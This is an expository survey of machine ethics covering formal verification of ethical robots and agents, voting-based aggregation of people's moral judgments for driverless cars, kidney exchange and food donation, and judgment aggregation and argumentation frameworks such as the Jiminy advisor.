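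The proofs also assume that the agent's information is correct. In the aircraft scenarios, the planners were hard-coded to return suitable plans with the right labels. If a real planner labelled a busy road as empty, the agent might land on it without violating any of the verified properties. Dennis and Fisher found the same gap in other ethical systems, whose case studies either derived facts from evidence in very simple ways or were given the facts directly. One of these systems was a "governor" that could veto attacks by autonomous weapons. Its designers acknowledged that their research assumed targets would be identified accurately "despite the fog of war".

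### Robots that predict harm

A robot that gathers its own information has to predict what its actions will do. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu gave a small robot a "consequence engine" that simulates each action the robot could take, together with the likely movements of everyone nearby. The engine scores each action by a weighted sum of how close any humans would be to danger, how close the robot would be to danger, and how close it would be to its goal. The robot takes the action with the highest score, so it may abandon its route to intercept someone heading for danger.

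In the 2014 experiments, other robots played the humans. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes a run in which two of them were in danger and the ethical robot dithered and rescued neither. This was probably because the scores changed as everyone moved, so the better rescue kept switching from one robot to the other. If so, even a proof that the robot always takes the best available action would not rule out this failure, because each change of direction was the best action at the time. Winfield called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

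In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) worked on verifying this kind of engine. They replaced the weighted sum with logical rules that compare how serious each outcome is and whether a human or a robot suffers it, and used AJPF to check the resulting agent. One property, as Dennis describes it, is that a human will not fall into a hole if the robot can always find a safe path to any human it believes to be in danger. A real robot may not always find a path, so they also used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely the human was to fall.

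### Making the reasoning visible

In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues developed the design further in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They added an ethical layer to an ordinary robot controller. A simulation module predicts the outcome of each proposed task, and a decision module chooses among them. If the controller's proposals are not good enough, a planner module can generate others, such as points where the robot could intercept a person walking towards danger. An "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, keeps a log that people can examine afterwards.

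The decision module is a BDI program with explicit rules, so a person can trace which beliefs and rules led to a choice. Bremner and colleagues also wrote a translator that lets AJPF build its model directly from the module's code. Their test case was Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to avoid injuring humans or letting them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself, in that order of priority.

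To verify the decision module, Bremner and colleagues isolated it from the rest of the robot and gave it every possible comparison between two or three tasks. For each pair of tasks, either could be better by the First Law, or they could be equally good. Three tasks make three pairs, so there are 27 combinations for the First Law alone. Dennis reports that whenever the module chose a task that violated the Third Law, every other task violated the First or Second. The check did not address whether Asimov's laws match what the people affected by the robot care about. Bremner and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they think we can show that it acts for the right reasons.

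### The house that would not evacuate

Asking the people affected to approve an agent's rules may not ensure that the rules are right. Dennis and her collaborators found a problem with this approach when they programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using anything bad as a means to something good. In a fire at night, the people inside can get out only if they can see, so the house has to turn on the lights. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity. This made the lights a bad means to a good end, so the program ruled out turning them on and the house did not evacuate anyone.

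Each line of this model looks harmless, and Dennis argues that many people would have approved it. She therefore recommends checking scenarios as well as the implementation. In this case, the designers tried to verify that the house would always evacuate people if there was a fire, day or night, regardless of other conditions.

The designers could not agree on how to fix the model. Dennis now leans towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which makes it a side effect. However, separating a harm from its cause also allowed the push in the footbridge case, so a designer who does it here needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. This change alone would also not be enough for the simplified model in Dennis's paper, where the house intends only that the lights come on and that people leave, and neither has a positive value. Double effect requires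 at least one good aim, so the designer would also have to list people's safety as something the house intends.

### Other ways to evaluate ethical agents

Zhong and colleagues classify the methods researchers use to evaluate machine ethics, including both formal and empirical ones. They also distinguish normative standards of ethical performance, such as conformity to a moral theory, from descriptive ones, such as agreement with people's actual judgments. The smart home did well by the normative standard because it applied double effect correctly, but presumably few people would agree with its decision.

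*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with the one an ethicist would make. This test could reveal a bad ranking that a proof of conformity would miss, but only in the dilemmas it includes. The paper itself uses Petri nets, a mathematical way of modelling how a system moves between states, to specify and check ethical decisions.

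It can be difficult even to say which ethical theory a system should conform to. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the papers by ethical theory and still disagreed on four after several rounds. The researchers also asked the systems' designers to check the classifications. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or extra citations, though most of the changes were minor.

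### Agents built on language models

AJPF can check the aircraft's agent because the agent's beliefs, plans and ranking are written as symbols, with few enough combinations to try. A large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, computes its answers using billions of learned numbers. No line of its code ranks hitting a person as worse than damaging a road, and its input can be almost any text. A model checker therefore has no ranking to test and far too many cases to explore.

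Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* describes the underlying trade-off between written rules, which cannot cover every situation, and learning, where designers do not control what the agent learns. Dennis thinks that formal verification of purely learned ethics may be beyond current methods. Engineers can still test such systems, and it helps to work out first which properties they want.

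Asking a language model for its reasons does not solve the problem. The rules in a BDI agent's log are the ones that produced its action, whereas a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its answer. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt et al., 2026) cites a review which found that evaluations of models' justifications do not test whether the reasoning supports the final decision. The paper also discusses a study in which models answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires, but endorsed values in the abstract that conflicted with their judgments of concrete cases.

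Kierans and colleagues want evaluations to require both a judgment and a valid derivation of it from a moral theory's principles. If the principles and the facts were written in logic, a theorem prover could check the derivation. But researchers have no shared dataset of such principles, and the model would first have to identify which features of the situation matter morally. A valid derivation in one case would also not guarantee one in the next.

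Another option is to verify only the program that makes the final choice, and not the language model. The uncrewed aircraft already works this way, since its designers assumed that the planner might use techniques that are hard to verify. A language model could propose plans and a small BDI agent could choose among them, much as a normative supervisor filters the actions of a learning agent. The proof would then cover the choice, but something would still have to label each plan with the concerns it violates. If the language model did the labelling, the BDI agent could choose a harmful plan because the model had labelled it harmless.

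Dennis suggests a related design for agents that learn their users' values. The agent would store what it learned as explicit rules or rankings, recheck them against standard scenarios while in use, and report any preference that seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics. A smart home that learned how much its owner hated wasting electricity could check whether it would still turn on the lights in a fire.

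## How can people's moral judgments be combined by voting?

A smart home can learn the values of the few people who live in it. A driverless car may endanger anyone on the road, and those people may disagree about what it should do. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed letting people vote, or rather letting statistical models of them vote, since nobody can hold an election in the second before a crash. Their method has four steps:

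- *Collect*: ask many people to choose between pairs of options.
- *Learn*: use each person's answers to build a model that predicts their choices between other options.
- *Summarise*: combine the individual models into one.
- *Vote*: when the car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to work out how the voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

The vote applies only if the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do.

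### Modelling each voter

Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Each session presents 13 dilemmas, and in each the visitor chooses which of two groups the car should spare. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described every option by 23 features. These include whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 character types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs.

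The program treats each person's choices as partly random. When someone considers an option x, its utility is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(x) and variance ½, and the person chooses the option with the higher utility. Statisticians call this a random-utility model. The mean is a weighted sum of the option's features, written β·x, where β is that person's list of 23 weights. The probability that they choose x over z is then

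P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than d. If the two means are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If x leads by 1, they choose it 84 per cent of the time. The program looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

A typical voter's 14 answers cannot determine 23 weights, so many different models fit those answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. The table shows how often the learned models and the true models gave the same winner from five options.

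| Answers per voter | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84.3% | 74.6% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 88.2% |

Models built from 14 answers about 23 features are presumably worse than any of these. The same test was impossible on the real data, because nobody knows which options the 1.3 million people would elect. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work by Kim and co-authors, who predicted Moral Machine answers more accurately by assuming that all the voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to model everyone else.

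### Averaging the models

Consulting 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so the third step replaces them with one. Its weights are the averages of the voters' weights:

β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N)/N

The car then only has to calculate β̂·x for each option and choose the highest.

Averaging people's weights can lead to a different choice from counting their votes. Suppose three people compare options a and b. For two of them a leads by 1, and for the third b leads by 3. The average lead for a is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −⅓, so the summary model chooses b. But a would win a vote among the three models, because the first two people would each choose it 84 per cent of the time and the third almost never, which averages 56 per cent.

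The third person has more influence because their weights are larger. Since the random part of the utility is the same size for everyone in this model, larger weights mean more consistent answers, not necessarily stronger feelings. Someone who always applies a simple rule, such as saving the passengers, therefore tends to have more influence than someone who finds the choices difficult.

Such reversals seem to be rare in practice. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner across the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. On 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. So averaging loses little of the information in the individual models, but these figures do not measure how well those models represent people.

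### Why the voting rules agree

Different voting rules can elect different winners from the same rankings, and Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect one. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters once the summary model is in place. Their theorem covers any rule with three properties:

- *Anonymity*: the rule ignores who cast which vote.
- *Neutrality*: it treats all options alike, so exchanging two options in every ranking exchanges them in the result.
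- *Monotonicity*: moving a winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose, and never turns a losing option into a winner.

The Borda count, plurality voting (which counts only first places) and many other common rules have these properties. Under the summary model, the option with the highest mean utility wins with all of these rules, though possibly in a tie.

The proof treats the summary model as an election, with each ranking's probability as the share of voters who hold it. Option a *swap-dominates* option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

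An option with a higher mean utility swap-dominates any option with a lower one. Suppose options a and b have utilities u and v, where u is greater than v, but we don't know which option has which. If utilities are normally distributed with equal variance, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability density when a has u and b has v to the density when they are swapped is 2(u − v)(μ(a) − μ(b)). This is positive if a has the higher mean, so a is more likely to have the higher utility, whatever utilities the other options have.

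Suppose that a rule with the three properties elected b and rejected a, although a swap-dominates b. Suppose also that wherever a ranking with a above b is more common than the same ranking with a and b swapped, we swap them in the surplus votes. This moves b up and a down, so by monotonicity b still wins and a still loses. But the new votes are the original ones with a and b swapped, so by neutrality a should now win. This contradiction shows that if b wins, a must win too. Some option has to win, and the one with the highest mean swap-dominates all the others, so it is always among the winners.

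### What the model leaves out

The theorem assumes that everyone's ranking is a random variation on one shared scale of utilities, so it does not show that voting rules would agree about people's real opinions. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example that breaks this assumption. Half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. The table gives the Borda scores with one voter from each half.

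| Option | All five options | Without u and v |
|---|---|---|
| x | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| y | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| u | 3 + 1 = 4 | – |
| w | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| v | 2 + 0 = 2 | – |

The Borda count elects x from the five options but y when u and v drop out. With all five options available, u and v widen x's lead over y in the first ranking because they come between them. A car that used the Borda count on these rankings could switch from sparing one group to sparing another because two options it wasn't going to choose had become unavailable.

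Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the summary model, where the Borda count satisfies Arrow's condition on choice functions. But the model achieves this consistency by excluding electorates like the one in the example, where neither x nor y swap-dominates the other because exchanging them in either ranking gives a ranking that nobody holds. Moral disagreement often divides people into camps, and a single scale with random variation treats that division as noise. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters with a mixture of models instead, but their theorem would no longer apply and the choice of voting rule would matter again.

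*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) keeps a separate set of utilities for each voter and adds a similar kind of noise. It proves an upper bound on the ratio of the best option's total utility to the Borda winner's. The bound is always above 2, so it does not guarantee that the Borda count elects the option with the highest total.

### Kidneys and food donations

Two other projects learned from people's comparisons but used the results differently. Noothigattu and colleagues describe one by Freedman and co-authors on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The researchers asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient, then used the answers to give each type a weight. The chance that a random person prefers one type to another is proportional to its weight, so if 90 per cent prefer a young patient to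 an old one, the weights are in the ratio 9 to 1.

The exchange program first finds the sets of swaps that give the most people a kidney. It uses the weights only to break ties, choosing the set whose patients have the highest total weight. The moral survey therefore never reduces the number of transplants. However, Noothigattu and colleagues object that a ratio of 9 to 1 in people's choices does not make a young patient nine times as valuable to society. This matters when the program adds up the weights, because they would be the same whether nine people in ten preferred the young patient slightly or thought the difference was enormous.

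The other project was a collaboration with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which food pantry or other organisation receives each donation. Lee and co-authors called the system WeBuildAI. Its voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each compared up to about 100 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance and how recently they had received a donation. Models based on these comparisons predict the voters' choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

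Because there are so few voters and no split-second decision is needed, the program can skip the summary. For each donation, it predicts every voter's ranking of hundreds of organisations and combines the rankings with a voting rule. Kahng, Lee and colleagues call this *virtual democracy* in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). The theorem about swap dominance does not apply to this approach, so the designers had to choose a rule.

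### Voting with predicted votes

Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that usually gives the same result for the predicted rankings as for the true ones. They assume that each predicted ranking is a random distortion of the voter's true ranking, under a model that Colin Mallows introduced in 1957. The probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options that it puts in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1. The predictions are noisier when φ is closer to 1. Two options next to each other in the true ranking stay in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), and options further apart are less likely to change places.

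Their main theorem is that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart in the true election, the predicted votes are unlikely to reverse their order. For any positive number ε, there is a gap large enough that, with n voters, the probability of a reversal is at most εⁿ. This is because errors in predicting a voter's ranking rarely move an option many places, and with many voters the upward and downward errors largely cancel out in the average.

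The theorem does not give a usable figure for the gap, so Kahng and colleagues also simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 options. When φ was 0.3 or less, the Borda count never reversed two options, even though neighbouring options swap 23 per cent of the time at φ = 0.3. With more noise it reversed some pairs, mostly those with similar scores.

Kahng and colleagues prove that a large family of other rules lacks this robustness. These rules follow the majority's preference on every pair of options whenever those preferences form a consistent ranking. Suppose there are 40 options and 100 voters. 55 voters rank x first and y second, and the other 45 rank y first and x last, so a majority prefers x to y. If predictions reverse neighbouring options 20 per cent of the time, about 11 of the 55 will appear to prefer y. Almost none of the 45 will appear to prefer x, because they rank the two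 options so far apart. The predicted vote is then about 56 to 44 for y, and this error becomes more likely with more voters in the same proportions.

The Borda count gives y an average score of 38.45 and x 21.45 on the true votes, so it elects y with or without the prediction errors. Someone who thinks x should win because a majority prefers it to every other option could say that the Borda count is reliably wrong here. Robustness to errors is a good reason to choose between rules that are otherwise equally acceptable, but it cannot show which result is right for the true votes.

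Robustness may favour the Borda count more generally. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) conjectures that, among fair rules that never elect an option that loses every head-to-head contest, the Borda count best preserves the result when votes are randomly corrupted. He derives this for three candidates when the corrupted votes are almost unrelated to the originals. He has no guess about which rule is best if it must instead elect any option that wins every head-to-head contest.

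412 Food Rescue's system uses the Borda count partly because it is easy to explain. Users can click on a recommended organisation to see its average position in each stakeholder group's predicted rankings. The stakeholders decided how much weight each group should have.

### Do individual mistakes wash out?

Even a perfect prediction of someone's answers will reproduce their mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a 2017 argument by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors that combining many people's views may produce a system that is morally better than any one person, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate".

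Voting removes idiosyncratic errors, which point in different directions, but strengthens errors that most people share. Suppose 101 people vote on a question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

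We can apply this test without assuming that moral questions have correct answers. A person can make a mistake by their own standards, for example by clicking the wrong button or overlooking something they care about. If these slips are random, people should sometimes give different answers when they face the same question again.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), by Boerstler and co-authors, tested whether people's moral judgments are stable by asking them, in ten separate sessions, the same questions about who should receive a kidney. The groups were small. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

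Whether random changes of mind affect the result depends on the margin and the number of voters. Suppose a group of 51 people would normally vote 27 to 24, a majority of about 53 per cent. If each person independently gives the opposite of their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, the usual minority will win about a third of elections. With a million voters and the same percentage majority, it would almost never win. Random changes of mind are therefore a bigger problem for a few dozen stakeholders voting on food donations than for visitors to Moral Machine.

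### When people change their minds for a reason

Not all changes in people's answers are random. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney questions with a larger group. People answered 60 questions per session in up to five sessions, and six of the questions appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the question. They did so more often when each patient was better in some respects and worse in others. People who dropped out or failed the checks may well have been less consistent.

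Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is hard to explain by slips alone. Some people seemed to simplify their decisions over time by considering fewer features of the patients, while others changed in no obvious direction. Prediction errors were 5 to 16 per cent higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable.

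If someone's later answers reflect more thought, the designer should presumably use those and ignore the earlier ones, but the earlier answers may be better if the person was getting tired and taking shortcuts. Averaging the answers treats the change as noise in both cases. As Keswani and colleagues point out, people's choices alone reveal little about why those choices changed.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation and asked for their reasons. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of some judgments, often because they wanted to know more about the patients. A forced choice between two patients doesn't record people's reasons, doubts or changes of opinion. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for these decisions,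 but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight.

### Mistakes that all the models share

For ten of the 20 people interviewed, the importance of a feature did not always rise steadily with its value, for example because they used thresholds. The models of Moral Machine voters cannot represent this, because they multiply each feature by a fixed weight. Suppose everyone thinks that a patient's drinking is irrelevant up to two drinks a day and counts against the patient after that. A model with one weight for drinking, fitted to answers about light and heavy drinkers, will count every drink against the patient. It will therefore predict that everyone slightly prefers a patient who never drinks to an otherwise identical patient who has one drink a day, although nobody has this preference.

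Adding voters or using the Borda count would not correct this error. Kahng and colleagues' theorem assumes that prediction errors are independent across voters, but here the predictions all go wrong in the same way. An accuracy of 90 per cent is consistent with either scattered errors or one error repeated for every voter.

The list of features can also introduce a shared error. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data describe people by gender and profession, which perhaps should not determine who lives, but leave out the probability and degree of harm. Voters therefore had no way to express a preference for a small chance of killing two people over the certainty of killing one.

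Voters' answers can depend on which question they are asked. Yu and colleagues report that people are more willing to have other people's self-driving cars sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians than to have their own cars do so. The same electorate could therefore vote one way on what cars in general should do and the other way on what their own cars should do. Yu and colleagues also note that people's stated preferences often do not match their behaviour.

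### Language models as voters

Asking a language model for moral judgments would be cheaper than asking thousands of people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of several models with those people had made in earlier studies of kidney allocation. In one experiment, each model answered a set of 14 questions 60 times, comparing patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models came from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

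Like most people, the models usually favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They often differed from people when the patients had different numbers of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently preferred the patient with fewer dependents. Each model's answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 questions, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of the models' answers, depending on the model.

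This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it compares 60 runs of one program with a crowd of different people. One person who answered the questions 60 times might be fairly consistent too. But sixty copies of the same opinion contain no more information about a population than one, and a model used in place of an electorate has to reproduce the crowd's range of opinions, because the size of a minority can affect the result of a Borda count.

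The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, though people often did. Training the models further on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express more indecision, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern. If a designer used one of these models to simulate every voter, its mistake about dependents would appear in every simulated vote, and adding voters would make the wrong answer look unanimous.

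## What if people disagree about reasons as well as options?

A vote over options records what each person would choose, but not why. A program that has to explain its decisions also needs to combine people's reasons. Judgment aggregation, a branch of social choice theory, does this by combining their yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions.

Suppose a care home is deciding whether its robot may lock the front door at night. A nurse, a resident's daughter and the robot's manufacturer each judge three propositions. They agree that the third is true exactly when the first two are both true.

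| | Locking the door causes avoidable harm | Such harm forbids locking it | Locking it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | yes | yes | yes |
| Daughter | yes | no | no |
| Manufacturer | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Everyone's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not. A majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

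Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a sharper example. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One thinks the device would not work, one thinks the danger is not serious, and one thinks the loss of pay would be unbearable. All three oppose the sacrifice, but a majority accepts each of the three premises that would justify it.

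### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether any other procedure could do better than majority voting. They wanted the group's judgments to be *complete* (for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), *consistent* (the group never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (the group accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from those it accepts). They also placed three conditions on the procedure:

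- *Universal domain* (Arrow's unrestricted domain, applied to judgments): each person may hold any judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: as with voting rules, it ignores who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

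List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all these requirements if there are at least two people and the propositions include P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

The care home example shows why. Two people accept the first premise, two accept the second, and two accept that locking the door is *not* forbidden. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it denies the conclusion that follows from the two premises. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that locking the door is forbidden, which implies the premises it rejected.

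The argument extends to any larger odd number of people. We can add people in pairs, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything, and the three propositions will still have equal support. With an even number, the conclusion can have as many supporters as opponents, so the group would have to accept both the conclusion and its negation, or neither.

### Ways around the theorem

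Systematicity is the most demanding of the three conditions, and a *premise-based* rule does not satisfy it. The group votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, so the robot may not lock the door. The group then has reasons for its decision, but the same rule would impose the pay sacrifice that every employee opposes. Someone also has to decide which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about this, because one person may treat as a conclusion what another treats as a premise.

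A *conclusion-based* rule counts only the votes on the conclusion, so the robot may lock the door, but the group has no agreed reason for the decision. If a resident asks whether locking the door is allowed because it is harmless or because the harm is justified, the robot cannot answer.

A *distance-based* rule chooses the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest disagreements with people's own judgments, summed over all the people and propositions. In the care home, the nurse's set differs from each of the other two on two propositions, so it scores four. The daughter's and the manufacturer's sets also score four, and rejecting all three propositions scores five. The three people's sets therefore tie, although one forbids locking the door and two allow it.

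The result can also depend on how the designer writes the list of propositions. If the list includes the conclusion twice, in different words, the nurse's judgments involve six disagreements, while the daughter's and the manufacturer's involve five each. The robot may therefore lock the door, although nobody has changed their mind.

List and Pettit discuss other ways to avoid the problem. Majority voting gives consistent results with an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. No such line exists in the care home example.

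A group can also require more than a simple majority. If there are k propositions and the group accepts a judgment only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, its judgments will be consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each accepted judgment, so at least one member accepts them all. For the three people in the care home, this threshold requires unanimity, so the group would reach no judgment on any of the propositions.

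### Protecting the person who disagrees most

Majority and distance-based rules can ignore a minority completely. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, define two properties intended to prevent this. Both measure how badly a result serves a person by counting the propositions on which it differs from that person's judgments. The *maximin* property requires the highest count to be as low as possible. The *equity* property requires the gap between the highest and lowest counts to be as small as possible.

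Suppose nine people agree with the nurse's judgments and a tenth rejects all three propositions. A distance-based rule selects the nurse's judgments. A maximin rule selects either the daughter's judgments or the manufacturer's, which differ from each of the nine people's on two propositions and from the tenth person's on one. Both of these sets of judgments allow the robot to lock the door, and the maximin rule would give the same result if 999 people agreed with the nurse.

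This gives one dissenter a lot of influence, and it may not protect the people who most need protection. The rule helps the person whose opinions are furthest from the result, but the resident who suffers most from the locked door may hold quite typical opinions.

Equity can have stranger results. If only the nurse and the manufacturer vote, the only set of judgments equally far from both is the daughter's, which differs from each of theirs on two propositions. The group would then reject the one proposition both voters accept, that such harm forbids locking the door. Botan and colleagues use the same pair of judgments as an example, but the winners they list do not match their definitions. They also prove that no rule can satisfy both properties. In their proof, one possible result differs from one person's judgments on one issue and from another person's on three, while a second possible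 result differs from each person's on four. Equity requires the second result, although it is worse for both people.

People can also gain by exaggerating under either property. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their judgments, and Botan and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule satisfies either maximin or equity. Suppose a home has six safety features that it can only switch on in a fixed order: the first two together, then the third, then the last three together. One person wants the first three and another wants none. A rule satisfying either property selects the first two. If the first person pretends to want all six, the rule selects the first three, which is what that person wanted.

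Under any maximin rule, nobody can gain by refusing to take part or by reporting the opposite of their true judgment on every issue. No equity rule guarantees either protection, so maximin seems the better choice when people may act strategically.

The results are also hard to compute. For equity, a program can find the smallest achievable gap by binary search, but each step may be as hard as finding values that make a logical formula true. The corresponding problem for maximin is about as hard, and both remain difficult even when the propositions are logically independent. Botan and colleagues suggest using answer set programming, whose solvers often work well on such problems.

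### Arguments that attack each other

These rules record which reasons people accept, but not how one reason counters another. Formal argumentation represents this. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung defined an *argumentation framework* as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which others.

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, apply the idea to a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home can do nothing, alert the parents or also alert the police. There are five arguments:

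- *Parents*: the parents should deal with bad behaviour, so the home should not call the police.
- *Manufacturer*: the home should protect its customers' privacy, so it should not call the police.
- *Law*: the teenager is breaking the law, so the home should call the police.
- *Medicine*: smoking for medical purposes does not count as illegal.
- *Recreation*: an observation shows that the purpose is not medical.

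Law conflicts with both Parents and Manufacturer. Medicine attacks Law by blocking the step from smoking to illegality, and Recreation attacks Medicine.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks another. It *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Here there are two, one containing Law and Recreation, and the other containing Parents, Manufacturer and Recreation. Each is a coherent position, and the framework does not rank one above the other.

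Trevor Bench-Capon's *value-based argumentation* uses values to explain why reasonable people choose differently. Each practical argument promotes a value, and an *audience* is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

Suppose that Law promotes legality, Parents promotes family autonomy and Manufacturer promotes privacy. An audience that ranks legality first accepts Law and rejects the other two, while an audience that ranks it last does the reverse. Both accept Recreation, because factual arguments do not depend on values. If the purpose were medical, Medicine would defeat Law for both audiences, and they would agree not to call the police despite their different values.

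The 2018 paper instead finds the preferred extensions first and then compares the sets of values they promote. Suppose that legality ranks highest and health lowest, and that both extensions promote health. Under what Liao and colleagues call the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The extension with Law then wins. Under their elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that ranks no higher than any value in the first. Both sets contain health, the lowest-ranked value, so the extensions tie. People who agree on a ranking of values may therefore still disagree about whether to call the police.

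### The Jiminy advisor

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) developed this into a more general system. They reject majority rule, and do not fix an overall ranking of values or stakeholders because people may not agree on one. The stakeholders cannot be available whenever a device has to decide, so each supplies a set of norms in advance. Some norms impose obligations, some grant permissions, and others state that one thing counts as another.

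Their main example is a smart speaker that has picked up information about a grave danger to society. The stakeholders supply these norms:

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer's devices should comply with the law. Companies doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. |
| Users | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that finds a grave threat should report it. |
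| Manufacturer | A device that finds a grave threat should collect data without the users' permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

The system builds arguments by applying norms to the facts. An argument attacks another if its conclusion conflicts with the other's conclusion or with one of the steps leading to it. Facts take priority over obligations, and so do permissions, because they represent exceptions. The Jiminy then looks for an agreement at four levels:

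1. *Each stakeholder separately.* The law's norms favour complying with the law, the users' favour protecting privacy, and the manufacturer's favour collecting data without permission. Each of these conflicts with the other two.
2. *Everyone's arguments together.* Arguments from different stakeholders can now defeat one another. Two positions survive: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy.
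3. *Everyone's norms together.* The system can now build arguments from several stakeholders' norms. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR together imply that the speaker should comply with the GDPR. This makes matters worse, because there are now three competing positions.
4. *Priorities among stakeholders.* The Jiminy has norms of its own about whose view prevails in which circumstances. Here the law takes priority over the manufacturer because the device collects data, and over the users because there is a grave threat. One position survives: comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat.

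Combining norms can also resolve a disagreement. In another version of the example, a permission not to protect users' privacy replaces the legal norm about the GDPR. Combined with the manufacturer's norm about registration, this permission defeats the argument for privacy, so the third level produces a decision without ranking anyone.

Unlike a vote, this process ignores how many stakeholders support an argument. It also prevents stakeholders from using their own disputed claims to trigger a rule that puts them first. And it can explain a recommendation by listing the objections to it and what defeated each one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which describes the Jiminy, suggests that people may find such explanations easier to follow because they convey a sense of cause and effect.

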